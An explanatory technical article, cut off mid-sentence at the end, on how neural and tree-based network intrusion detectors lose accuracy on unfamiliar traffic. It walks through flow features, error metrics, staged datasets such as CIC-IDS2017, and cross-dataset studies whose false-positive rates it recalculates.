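# Neural intrusion detectors on unfamiliar traffic: missed attacks, false alarms and the risk to critical infrastructure

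## What does a neural intrusion detector learn, and what counts as unfamiliar traffic?

A neural intrusion detector is software that monitors a computer network or an industrial process and raises an alarm when the output of a neural network indicates an attack. A neural network is a mathematical function with anywhere from a few hundred to many millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers use a training procedure to adjust these numbers until the function's outputs fit recorded traffic, rather than writing rules into it. The detector is then used on live traffic, which may or may not resemble the recordings.

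The training distribution is the range of inputs in the recordings used to train the detector, and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the traffic the detector receives in use. Unfamiliar traffic is live traffic that differs in this way.

### Signatures and learned patterns

Signature matching is the older kind of detection and is still widely used. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a signature as a "recognizable, distinguishing pattern associated with an attack", such as a particular string of bytes in a virus. A tool like Snort, which Martin Roesch wrote in 1998 and Cisco now maintains, compares passing traffic with a list of these patterns and raises an alarm on a match. Feng and Sakurai (2025), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, credit the method with high accuracy and few false alarms on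 known attacks. But it misses attacks that have no signature, and attackers can disguise a known attack by encrypting or re-encoding its content. The list also has to be updated constantly.

Dorothy Denning proposed a different approach in 1987, in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Her model keeps a statistical profile of how each user normally behaves, such as how often they log in and which files they open, and flags behaviour that departs from it. It rests on the hypothesis that someone who breaks into a system will use it abnormally. Neural networks came to the field later. The earliest example in Feng and Sakurai's survey dates from 2001, and deeper networks followed in the 2010s. Feng and Sakurai write that, after more than two decades of work, neural detection still faces significant challenges in practical deployment.

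Learned detectors come in two types. A supervised detector trains on examples labelled as attack or normal and learns what separates the two groups. An anomaly detector, the descendant of Denning's model, trains only on normal data and flags whatever departs from it. It doesn't need examples of attacks, which are scarce, but it measures only how unusual traffic is, and much unusual traffic is harmless.

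### From packets to an alarm

In an invented example, an operator's workstation at a waterworks sends a pump controller a command to raise its target pressure from 5 bar to 6. The two machines communicate in packets, small units of data that each carry the addresses of the sender and receiver. They exchange nine packets over a single connection. Three open the connection, three carry the command, the reply and an acknowledgement, and three close it.

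A flow tool condenses the nine packets into one record, called a flow. It groups packets that share the same two addresses, two port numbers and transport protocol. A port number marks the service on a machine that a message is meant for. The tool then computes statistics over the group. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) write in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that flow records are popular because encryption, privacy rules and the volume of traffic make packet contents hard to inspect.

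The statistics depend on the tool. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* lists the more than 80 features computed by CICFlowMeter, a widely used program. The program treats the direction of the first packet as "forward" and counts packets, bytes and time gaps separately for each direction. TCP is a protocol that explicitly opens and closes connections, and the program normally ends a TCP record at the packet that announces the close. UDP has no closing step, so the program ends a UDP record after a set time, such as 600 seconds. A tool with a different rule for ending records could report a different packet count for the same exchange.

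The next step turns the record into a feature vector, a fixed list of numbers. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, used sixteen entries: eight for coarse categories of port number, four for the protocol, and four for flag bits, which mark events such as the opening and closing of a TCP connection. For the pump command, the entries for "TCP" and "destination port below 1024" would be 1, but no entry would hold the new target pressure. Hakim and colleagues then rescaled each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They calculated both figures from the training data and used them for every other network, so a value that is ordinary at a new site can be extreme after rescaling, when it enters the neural network.

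The neural network converts the vector into a score. One of the networks in the same experiments passes the sixteen numbers through layers of 16 and 8 units to two outputs, one for normal and one for attack. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, and the weights and offsets come to 426 adjustable numbers in all. Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ w(yᵢ) · log p̂ᵢ(yᵢ)

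Here yᵢ is the correct label of example i, p̂ᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the neural network assigns to that label, and w is a weight that can make one class count for more than the other. With a weight of 1, an example adds about 0.1 to the loss if its correct label receives a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if that label receives 0.01. Confident errors on the training data therefore dominate the adjustments. The loss is computed only on the training data, so errors on other traffic add nothing to it.

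In use, the detector raises an alarm when its score, the probability it assigns to "attack", exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it treats a pump command that scores 0.03 as normal.

An anomaly detector produces the feature vector in the same way but computes its score differently. A common neural design is the autoencoder, which compresses the vector through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. After training on normal data, it usually reconstructs normal vectors closely and unusual ones poorly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score.

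### One event in three data forms

The flow is only one way to record the pump command. A detector may instead receive the packets themselves or readings from the pump's sensors. These are different data forms, a term that covers both the method of recording traffic and the tool that turns it into numbers.

| Data form | The pump command as the detector receives it | What is absent |
|---|---|---|
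| Packet | Workstation to controller, port 502, "write value", 6 bar | The effect on the pump |
| Flow | TCP, port 502, 9 packets, 24 bytes of content, 0.04 seconds | The command and its value |
| Process reading | Pressure second by second: 5.0, 5.0, 5.3, 5.7, 6.0 bar | The sender and the connection |

Information missing from a detector's input limits what it can detect. If an intruder at the same workstation sent a command for 12 bar, the flow record could be identical to the one for 6 bar. The packet would show the dangerous value unless it was encrypted, and the pressure readings would begin to climb. A jammed valve would also make the readings climb, so the readings alone would not distinguish the fault from the intrusion.

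### Counting the errors

Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 flows, of which 100 belong to attacks.

| | Flagged | Passed as normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detector misses 20 of the 100 attacks and raises false alarms on 45 of the 900 normal samples. Recall is the share of attacks that it flags, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that it flags, which is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, which is 80 out of 125, or 64%.

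The F1 score combines precision and recall in one figure, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.71. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the table. An MCC of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance; this detector scores 0.68.

The detector's accuracy, the share of all samples it judges correctly, is 93.5%. This is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 90% on the same flows. Hakim and colleagues chose F1 over accuracy for this reason.

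Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of traffic that is attack traffic. If attacks made up half of the flows, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 94%. Many published tests use such balanced samples, so their F1 scores are hard to compare with those from tests where attacks are rare.

All of these figures hold for one threshold. A lower threshold can catch more attacks but will tend to flag more normal traffic too. An operator can choose the threshold by first setting an alarm budget, a false-positive rate based on how many false alarms the staff can handle.

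### Industrial traffic

The pump and its controller are operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and networks that run physical processes. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) lists industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems as examples.

Operational technology (OT) traffic mostly follows machines' schedules, while office traffic follows people's irregular activity. Stouffer and colleagues describe OT traffic as typically "more deterministic", meaning repeatable, predictable and designed. Much of it uses industrial protocols, such as Modbus and DNP3, that offices have no reason to use. OT equipment also stays in place for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office components.

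*Longitudinal Behavioural Analysis of Industrial IoT Network Traffic Using Passive Monitoring* (2026) shows how regular traffic on such a network can be. Over about three months on a factory production line, a central server requested each device's status at regular intervals, and the replies in normal operation averaged 131 to 134 bytes. The line used HTTP, the standard web protocol, rather than one of the specialised protocols common in OT.

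This regularity suits even a very simple anomaly detector. The factory study used the z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, which expresses how many standard deviations σ a measurement x lies from its normal mean μ. With the threshold at three standard deviations, about 99.7% of normal measurements would pass if they followed a bell curve. The rules raised alarms on two staged attacks, a scan and a flood of connection requests, which are easy to detect because both sharply change the number of connections.

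### Where the training data come from

Organisations rarely share recordings of their network traffic because it contains private data. Researchers mostly use public datasets instead, whose makers stage the attacks themselves.

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created its *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* by recording a test network for five days in July 2017. Software imitated the web, mail and file-transfer habits of 25 users. Monday had only normal traffic, and the attacks ran at set hours from Tuesday to Friday. The institute and Canada's Communications Security Establishment produced a larger successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, on Amazon's cloud, where 50 machines attacked a simulated company network of 420 machines and 30 servers. In both datasets, the labels come from the attack schedule and the addresses and ports involved.

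Two other datasets more closely resemble industrial settings. Edge-IIoTset records traffic from a test bed of networked household and industrial devices under fourteen categories of attack. For the gas-pipeline dataset, Thomas Morris and colleagues at Mississippi State University logged Modbus messages from a laboratory-scale pipeline while injecting false commands and false readings, among other attacks. This dataset combines network data with process readings, such as the pressure in the pipe.

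Staging gives researchers labels that they could hardly get otherwise, but it also leaves artifacts in the data. El Mahdaouy and colleagues list labelling errors and an artificial separation in time between normal and attack traffic among the known faults of the two Canadian datasets. In CIC-IDS2017, a single machine launched most types of attack, so its address predicts the label very well in that dataset but is useless on any other network. The address is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label because of how the data was made rather than what an attack does.

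### Four kinds of shift

Live traffic can differ from training data in ways that are easier to separate with some notation. Let x be the feature vector and y the label, attack or normal. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y) is how often each label occurs, which for attacks is the base rate. A supervised detector estimates P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input.

A change in the form of the data can alter the inputs even when the network itself stays the same. Hakim and colleagues had this problem with WUSTL-IIoT-2021, a recording of an industrial test bed made with a flow tool called Argus. The export contains no TCP flags, so they filled the four flag entries with zeros. In the training data a zero meant that a flag was not set, but here it meant only that the information was unavailable. This shifts the input distribution P(x). The relation P(y | x) can shift too,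 because the same numbers now stand for different events, though the base rate need not change.

Moving the detector to another site can change all three. Different devices produce different traffic, which changes P(x). The base rate also differs. Attacks make up 10.6% of the sample that Hakim and colleagues drew from Gotham 2025, a recording of 104 devices, and 7.3% of their sample from WUSTL-IIoT-2021. The relation can change too, since a remote session is a strong sign of an attack at a plant where nobody logs in remotely but is routine at one whose maintenance contractor works from another town.

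Traffic can change in a similar way over time on the same network. *Longitudinal Behavioural Analysis of Industrial IoT Network Traffic Using Passive Monitoring* describes a factory that switched off many of its devices for planned stoppages in mid-July and at the end of August. Traffic dropped, then spiked as connections broke off and resumed. P(x) changed abruptly, but the researchers confirmed no attack in the whole period, so the labels did not change with it. A lasting change would also affect the relation between traffic and labels. For example, if new device software lengthened every reply to 150 bytes, a length that was once suspicious would become normal.

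A new kind of attack changes the inputs that attacks produce but leaves normal traffic as it was. Suppose a detector was trained on password guessing and floods of requests, both of which generate bursts of connections. An intruder who already has a valid password and sends the pump one harmful command generates a single short flow, much like the operator's. Every such flow in the training data was normal, so P(y | x) has changed for inputs that the detector has learned to treat as normal. Some new attacks may instead produce inputs unlike any in the recordings, and the training data do not determine whether such inputs are attacks.

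In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that intrusion detection often requires finding novel activity, while machine learning is better at finding activity that resembles past examples. This problem clearly affects supervised detectors, but it also affects anomaly detectors. Anomaly detectors need no examples of past attacks, but they still learn to recognise traffic that resembles past normal traffic. Both a new attack and a planned stoppage can differ from that traffic.

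In practice, these shifts often occur together. Researchers usually study them with a cross-dataset test, in which they train a detector on data from one network and test it, without retraining, on data from another. When Hakim and colleagues trained on Edge-IIoTset and tested on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, the form of the data, the site and the mix of attacks all changed. Scores usually fall in such a test, but the size of the fall alone does not show which changes caused it.

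## How much worse do detectors perform on a network they were not trained on?

Detectors usually perform much worse on a dataset they were not trained on. Those with F1 scores above 0.95 on their own dataset often fall below 0.5 on another, and some do worse than guessing. The size of the drop depends heavily on which two networks researchers pair and which one supplies the training data.

### From one industrial network to two others

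In July 2026, Hakim and colleagues published the test closest to industrial use. They trained four small detectors on packet records from Edge-IIoTset, using the same sixteen features for each. One was a decision tree, which classifies a record through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. The other three were neural networks: the feed-forward network described earlier, with layers of 16 and 8 units; a convolutional network, which passes small filters along the list of features; and an LSTM, which processes the list one entry at a time and carries information forward.

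On held-out records from Edge-IIoTset, each detector reached an F1 of 0.97 and a recall of 95%. The printed scores imply a false-positive rate of about 0.7%. Hakim and colleagues then applied the same detectors, unchanged, to Gotham 2025, which also contains packet records, and to WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which contains flow records without TCP flags. F1 scores fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham and between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL.

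F1 doesn't show how much of the normal traffic a detector flags. The paper gives no false-positive rates, but they follow from its other figures. Let π be the base rate, R the recall, F the false-positive rate and A the accuracy. The detector is right about a share R of the attacks and a share 1 − F of the normal records, so

A = πR + (1 − π)(1 − F)

F = 1 − (A − πR) / (1 − π)

For the decision tree on WUSTL, π is 0.073, A is 0.078 and R is 0.976. The attacks it catches contribute 0.073 × 0.976 = 0.071 to the accuracy, so the normal records it correctly passes contribute the remaining 0.007. Normal records make up 0.927 of the sample, so the tree flags about 99% of them. The same calculation gives the following rates for the other detectors.

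| Detector | Gotham: F1 | Recall | Implied false-positive rate | WUSTL: F1 | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.180 | 56.7% | 57% | 0.134 | 97.6% | 99% |
| Feed-forward network | 0.253 | 58.2% | 36% | 0.104 | 74.3% | 99% |
| Convolutional network | 0.192 | 45.5% | 39% | 0.102 | 72.6% | 98% |
| LSTM | 0.275 | 61.2% | 34% | 0.093 | 66.5% | 99% |

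The tree's recall on WUSTL was 97.6%, but an operator would learn almost nothing from its alarms. In a sample of roughly 300,000 records, it detected about 21,400 attacks and raised about 276,000 false alarms.

The LSTM does worse than guessing on WUSTL, because it flags a smaller share of attacks than of normal records. Swapping its two outputs would give it a recall of 33.5% and a false-positive rate of about 1%, so it does separate some attacks from normal traffic but labels them the wrong way round. An operator would need labelled attacks from the new network to discover this.

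On Gotham, the tree flags attacks and normal records at the same rate, so it does no better than chance. The feed-forward network and the LSTM can still partly tell them apart, but even the LSTM's precision is only 17.8%, meaning more than four in five of its alarms are false.

A detector that flagged every record would have an F1 score of 0.19 on Gotham and 0.14 on WUSTL. None of the four detectors beats this on WUSTL, and only the feed-forward network and the LSTM clearly beat it on Gotham.

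Hakim and colleagues also scored the detectors on samples they describe as balanced. On these, the tree's F1 was 0.530 on WUSTL and 0.171 on Gotham, so WUSTL looked easier. At the natural base rates, Gotham looked easier. Hakim and colleagues rightly warn that the choice of sample can change which network appears harder. However, their balanced scores imply that attacks made up about 37% of the WUSTL sample and 10% of the Gotham sample, rather than 50% of each. This would explain why the Gotham scores barely differ between the two kinds of sample. The recall and false-positive rates do not depend on the base rate, and they clearly show that WUSTL was the harder network.

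Hakim and colleagues examined what the detectors relied on using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. Port categories were the five most important features for both the tree and the feed-forward network, making up 83% and 73% of the total importance respectively. The tree's top feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurs in 40.5% of the attack records in Edge-IIoTset but in only 0.42% of those in Gotham and 0.09% of those in WUSTL. Hakim and colleagues had replaced exact port numbers with coarse categories to prevent a known shortcut, but the detectors relied on the categories instead.

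This reliance probably explains only part of the failure, although Hakim and colleagues consider it sufficient. A detector that loses a sign of attack would be expected to miss attacks, but the tree missed just 2.4% of those in WUSTL. Nearly all its errors were false alarms on normal traffic, which the comparison of port categories leaves out. The zeros that stand in for WUSTL's missing TCP flags may have contributed, a possibility that Hakim and colleagues raise but did not test separately.

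Repeating the training from five random starting points did not change the main result. On the balanced Gotham sample, the mean F1 was 0.179 for the tree, 0.252 for the feed-forward network and 0.254 for the LSTM, each with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less. The convolutional network averaged 0.277 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so a single training run is weak evidence of how well that network will transfer.

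A small amount of labelled data from the new network helped some detectors. Hakim and colleagues set aside half of the balanced Gotham sample for this purpose and used up to a quarter of that half:

| Detector | F1 before | Result after adding Gotham data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.170 | No gain until 14,805 records, then 0.638 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.264 | 0.289 with 14,805 records |
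| Convolutional network | about 0.19 | No gain with any amount |
| LSTM | about 0.28 | 0.585 with 2,961 records, but 0.429 with 14,805 |

The tree's result is not comparable with the others because Hakim and colleagues retrained the tree on its original data plus the new records, but adjusted the neural networks on the new records alone. Comparing the LSTM with the convolutional network is more informative because both went through the same procedure. Hakim and colleagues did not try that procedure on WUSTL, so neither result shows how well it would work there.

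They also altered 100 records from Edge-IIoTset to mislead each detector. Accuracy fell by 88 percentage points for the feed-forward network and the LSTM, and by about half as much for the other two. The two detectors that transferred best to Gotham were also the easiest to mislead, but a single run on 100 records is weak evidence.

The experiment is limited by the size of its detectors, each under 8 kilobytes, and by their sixteen coarse features, which are nearly all that the three datasets have in common. Within Edge-IIoTset, accuracy was still 97.2%, not far below the 99.54% that the dataset's creators achieved with the full set of features. Richer features might still have helped on the other networks. Studies of the two Canadian datasets help show whether they would, since those datasets share nearly 80 features.

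### How random splits inflate the starting score

The drop in performance on a new network also depends on the detector's score on the original one, which researchers often overestimate. They usually shuffle all the flows in a dataset, train on 70% or 80% of them and test on the rest. But a single flood or password-guessing campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. Shuffling puts some of these in the training data and others in the test data, so a detector can score well by recognising near-copies.

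*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) measured the effect by training detectors on all campaigns but one and testing them on the one left out, repeating this for each campaign. The detectors used two methods built from decision trees. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, while XGBoost adds trees one by one to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Neither is a neural network, but the problem lies in the test and would affect a neural detector too.

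With a random split of CIC-IDS2017, the forest's F1 was 0.997. When whole campaigns were held out, XGBoost had the highest F1 of any detector, at 0.596, with a recall of 47%. When the detectors also had to name the type of attack, XGBoost recognised none of the infiltration flows and 0.5% of the password-guessing flows. The training and test data in these experiments came from the same dataset, recorded on one test network.

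Besides changing the split, Campos limited the depth of the trees in the stricter test and removed some normal traffic from the training data. Some held-out campaigns also used attack tools that appeared nowhere in the training data, so the result partly reflects unfamiliar attacks. The fall did not occur on every dataset. On UNSW-NB15, an older dataset in which every type of attack occurs in all four groups that Campos held out, the forest kept a balanced accuracy of 99.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of normal traffic that the detector passes. The same forest reached only 38.2% when it had to name the attack type.

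Specialised detectors did better on some attacks. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, an XGBoost detector trained only to recognise distributed floods raised recall on them from 0.2% to 68.4%, but about half of its alarms were false.

### Between the two Canadian datasets

Detectors should transfer easily between CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, because the same institute designed both datasets with the same flow tool, the same method of imitating users and many of the same attacks. The main difference is the network, which is far larger in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Campos trained three detectors on each dataset and tested them on the other. The third, AdaBoost, is an older method that also combines many simple classifiers. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published balanced accuracy.

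| Trained on → tested on | Detector | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 → 2018 | AdaBoost | 0.877 | 0.367 | 7% |
| 2017 → 2018 | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 11% |
| 2017 → 2018 | XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.235 | 0.1% |
| 2018 → 2017 | AdaBoost | 0.325 | 0.633 | 32% |
| 2018 → 2017 | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 8% |
| 2018 → 2017 | XGBoost | 0.256 | 0.295 | 21% |

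XGBoost fails differently in each direction. When trained on the 2017 data, it hardly ever raises a false alarm but misses more than three quarters of the attacks. When trained on the 2018 data, it misses about 70% of the attacks and also flags a fifth of the normal traffic. An operator who had seen only the first result would not expect so many false alarms in the second.

The high precision in the first direction is also partly due to the test sample. Campos cut the normal flows in the 2018 data from about 13.5 million to 2 million, so attacks made up 58% of the records. If all the normal flows were restored and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the forest's precision would drop from 0.90 to about 0.56.

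Scores that combine many classes can hide such failures. In *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kılıç and Şengül (2026) trained a random forest and XGBoost on the 2017 data to sort flows into normal traffic and seven types of attack. Their main measure was macro-F1, which weights the F1 of every class equally. It fell from about 0.90 to 0.127 for the forest and 0.119 for XGBoost on the 2018 data, while accuracy remained high. Missing columns cannot explain the drop, because the study aligned 80 features across the two datasets. A detector that labelled every flow normal would have a macro-F1 of roughly 0.11 to 0.13, because normal traffic makes up most of the dataset. Choosing fewer features and removing port numbers raised the forest's score to 0.207, but neither step noticeably helped XGBoost.

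These results agree with a larger, earlier study. In *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) ran 1,728 experiments on the two datasets and a corrected version of each. They compared a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and linear discriminant analysis (a simple method that separates classes with a weighted sum of the features), none of which is a neural network. The mean MCC was 0.946 within datasets and 0.294 across them. The second mean should be about 0.274, because the average counts one score of −0.15 as positive.

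Cantone and colleagues used random splits for their within-dataset tests, so the 0.946 is probably inflated in the way Campos measured. The drop to 0.274 therefore overstates how much performance the detectors lost by changing networks. The inflation does not affect the 0.274 itself, which is the figure that matters to someone installing the detector.

### Anomaly detectors

Anomaly detectors might transfer better because they never learn the details of particular attacks. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues tested this on the same two Canadian datasets in *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*. They trained an autoencoder and three other anomaly detectors on 50,000 normal flows from one dataset, used labelled attacks from that dataset to choose settings and thresholds, and tested the detectors on the other.

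The main measure was the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal flow, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The autoencoder scored 0.978 when trained and tested on the 2017 data, and 0.920 when trained and tested on the 2018 data. When tested on the other year's data, it scored 0.643 after training on 2017 and 0.575 after training on 2018. Across all four detectors, the AUROC fell by an average of 30%.

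Verkerken and colleagues conclude that the detectors still do better than a random classifier. That is true when measured by AUROC, which covers all thresholds, but an installed detector uses only one. The published recall, precision and sample sizes are enough to calculate how the autoencoder performs at the threshold set on its training network.

| Trained on → tested on | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
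|---|---|---|
| 2017 → 2017 | 98% | 16% |
| 2018 → 2018 | 92% | 23% |
| 2017 → 2018 | 90% | 81% |
| 2018 → 2017 | 83% | 91% |

The result in the last row is worse than guessing, since normal flows trigger the alarm more often than attacks do. Even the false alarm rates in the first two rows would be unworkable on a busy network. Verkerken and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on samples in which nearly three quarters of the flows were attacks, so false alarms had little effect on the score. The high share of attacks also inflates the autoencoder's F1 on the unfamiliar dataset, which was 0.82 in one direction and 0.77 in the other, while flagging every flow would have scored about 0.84 and 0.85.

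A poorly placed threshold accounts for some of these errors. The one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around normal data, had the best AUROC of any transferred detector, at 0.774 after training on the 2018 data. But with the threshold carried over from training, it flagged more than 99% of the normal flows. A new threshold could make it much more useful. The autoencoder would gain much less, because it ranks attacks above normal traffic only slightly more often than chance (AUROC 0.575).

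A detector can also miss many attacks on a new network. An isolation forest, which scores a flow by how few random splits separate it from the rest, missed 64% of the attacks after moving from the 2017 data to the 2018 data, while the autoencoder missed 10%. The change of network was the same for both, so the balance between missed attacks and false alarms depends on the detector too.

A common data format does not prevent this drop in performance. *Evaluation of Inter-Dataset Generalisability of Autoencoders for Network Intrusion Detection* (Sicic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2023) used four datasets that other researchers had converted to the same set of features in NetFlow, a widely used format for flow records. Cantone and colleagues report that the autoencoders' average AUROC fell from 0.966 when they were trained and tested on the same dataset to 0.611 across the twelve possible transfers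 from one dataset to another, and that some transfers did worse than chance.

### Do flawed datasets explain the loss?

Researchers have found serious errors in both Canadian datasets, which casts some doubt on this evidence. If labels are wrong or a flow tool garbles the records, a detector may learn the errors in one dataset and fail on the next for reasons that have little to do with real networks.

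Some errors come from the flow tool. In 2021, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen published a corrected version of CICFlowMeter. The original ended a TCP record at the first packet announcing a close, although each side of a connection sends one. In the earlier example of the pump command, the record would end at the seventh of the nine packets, and the last two could start a second record with no command in it. If the exchange were part of an attack, the second record could also be labelled "attack". The original tool also ignored reset packets, which end a connection abruptly. According to Cantone and colleagues, Engelen and colleagues rebuilt and relabelled more than 20% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017.

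Some of the labels are also wrong. Cantone and colleagues report that *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) found labelling errors in 6.67% of CIC-IDS2017 and 7.53% of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with more than 75% of the labels wrong for some attacks.

Correcting such errors can improve results considerably within one dataset. Campos repeated the whole-campaign test on CNS-IDS2017, the version of CIC-IDS2017 that Liu and colleagues corrected. XGBoost's F1 rose from 0.596 to 0.949 and its recall from 47% to 91%. Errors in the original data therefore caused part of the poor result. The corrected test may also have been easier, because Campos kept only the attacks that succeeded. Password-guessing flows against websites, for instance, dropped from 1,507 to 73.

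Campos did not test whether a detector trained on the corrected 2017 data would transfer, because the corrected 2018 data were too large to process. Cantone and colleagues did run such a test, with a different pair of corrected datasets. LycoS-IDS2017 is a corrected version of the 2017 data by other researchers, and Cantone and colleagues used the same extraction tool to produce a matching version of the 2018 data. Averaging their printed scores, with signs, gives this comparison:

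| Pair of datasets | Mean MCC within datasets | Mean MCC across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Corrected | 0.98 | 0.19 |

The corrections made each dataset easier to learn but worsened transfer between them. This is strong evidence that mislabelled or garbled flows do not cause most of the loss. It is not conclusive, because the corrected versions also use slightly different features and leave out the infiltration attack, and Cantone and colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 data remain difficult to label accurately.

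The corrections leave a second kind of flaw, which is that the staged attacks vary very little. In the corrected 2018 data, Cantone and colleagues found only 56 distinct records among 105,550 flows from one slow denial-of-service attack. In another attack, a flood of web requests, the average packet length was identical in every flow, while in the 2017 data it fell into three clusters. Someone had evidently run the attack tool with one fixed setting. Relabelling cannot add variety to such a recording, and a detector trained on it is unlikely to learn anything more general.

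These experiments show that detectors trained on a single staged dataset transfer badly. The researchers had no varied recordings from many real networks, so they couldn't test how badly a detector trained on such recordings would transfer.

Hakim and colleagues used neither of the Canadian datasets, so faults specific to those datasets cannot explain their results. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also used neither. It used UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, a collection of traffic from household and industrial devices. When a random forest was trained and tested on the same dataset, its accuracy was 95.1% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT. Its accuracy was 38.1% when it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, and 39.5% in the other direction. The reported scores imply that in both cross-dataset tests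 it flagged a larger share of normal records than of attacks.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of changing networks. Hossain and colleagues used all available features within each dataset but only the seven shared ones across datasets, and they did not report how well those seven work within a single dataset. One of their better results, an F1 of 0.875 on TON_IoT for logistic regression (a simple linear method) trained on UNSW-NB15, is also misleading. About 78% of the TON_IoT records are attacks, and the scores imply that the detector also flagged nearly every normal record as an attack.

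### What does carry over

Some learned patterns still work on a different network. Cantone and colleagues trained separate detectors for individual attacks and counted how many reached an MCC above 0.5 on another dataset. For seven attacks (mostly floods and other denial-of-service attacks, password guessing and botnet traffic), 40 of 112 combinations of detector and dataset pair did. None did for another slow denial-of-service attack, infiltration or the three web attacks. These figures are somewhat favourable because Cantone and colleagues kept the best of three runs each time.

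Detection transferred most consistently for Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding connections open while sending very little. The way the attack works produces long gaps between packets, so these gaps are likely to appear on any network. Its flows looked similar in both corrected datasets. With only two features per detector, the average loss was 39% for Slowloris, compared with 84% for the other attacks.

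Even successful transfers often worked in only one direction, so a good result in one direction is poor evidence about the other. Detectors for password guessing against file-transfer servers did very well when trained on the original 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data, but their MCC was below 0.01 the other way. Detectors for one type of web flood scored nearly perfectly when trained on the corrected 2018 data and tested on the corrected 2017 data, but close to zero in most other combinations. Cantone and colleagues suggest that one dataset may contain only a narrow version of an attack that the other covers more fully.

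The loss also depends on the target network. Cantone and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Popoola and colleagues trained a deep neural network on one NetFlow dataset and tested it on three others with the same features. Its F1 was 0.95 on the training dataset and 0.79, 0.63 and 0.29 on the others. The loss on industrial data can also be smaller than the one Hakim and colleagues measured. Their paper cites a 2026 study in which Bilal and colleagues removed addresses and ports from three industrial datasets and found losses of up to 30 points of macro-F1.

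### Neural networks and decision trees

Several of the studies above tested no neural networks, so their results may not apply to neural detectors. Within a single dataset, neural and non-neural detectors perform about equally well. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that ensembles of decision trees beat the best deep network on the same data by 0.5 to 1.2 points of F1.

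Findings about unfamiliar networks conflict, but neural detectors did better than traditional ones in two studies. Berjawi, Khatoun and Fenza (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, report that a feed-forward neural network transferred better between the two Canadian datasets than traditional methods such as decision trees and random forests, although every detector's performance fell significantly. In the Gotham results of Hakim and colleagues, the feed-forward network and the LSTM also kept some ability to detect attacks, while the tree performed at chance.

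On WUSTL, the tree had the highest F1 of the four detectors, but only because it flagged almost everything. Subtracting the false-positive rate from recall gives a fairer comparison. On that measure, the tree scored about −2 percentage points, close to chance, while the three neural networks scored between −25 and −33, meaning they flagged a much larger share of normal traffic than of attacks. Hakim and colleagues' tests therefore support neural networks on one target network and count against them on the other.

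Using a simpler model does not guarantee better transfer either. In the experiments of Cantone and colleagues, linear discriminant analysis was the weakest method when trained and tested on the same dataset. Across datasets, it produced both the best result, an MCC of 0.60, and the worst, −0.15, on the same pair of corrected datasets with the training and test roles swapped. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) compared seven supervised and anomaly detectors on four datasets. None worked on all four, and swapping the training and test datasets could change the result substantially. The anomaly detectors transferred better overall, but the false-positive rates implied by Verkerken and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage may disappear once a single threshold is chosen.

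## Why does a trained network misjudge traffic it has never seen?

A trained network gives every input a score, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Training determines what the score should be only where the data contain examples. Elsewhere, the score depends on how the fitted function extrapolates, which features it relies on and how engineers prepared its inputs. The network can therefore miss attacks, raise false alarms or both, often with high confidence.

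### Every input gets a verdict

Consider an invented detector with a single feature, the average packet length of a flow. In the training data, this length has a mean of 500 bytes and a standard deviation of 100. The detector rescales a length x and converts it into p, the probability of an attack:

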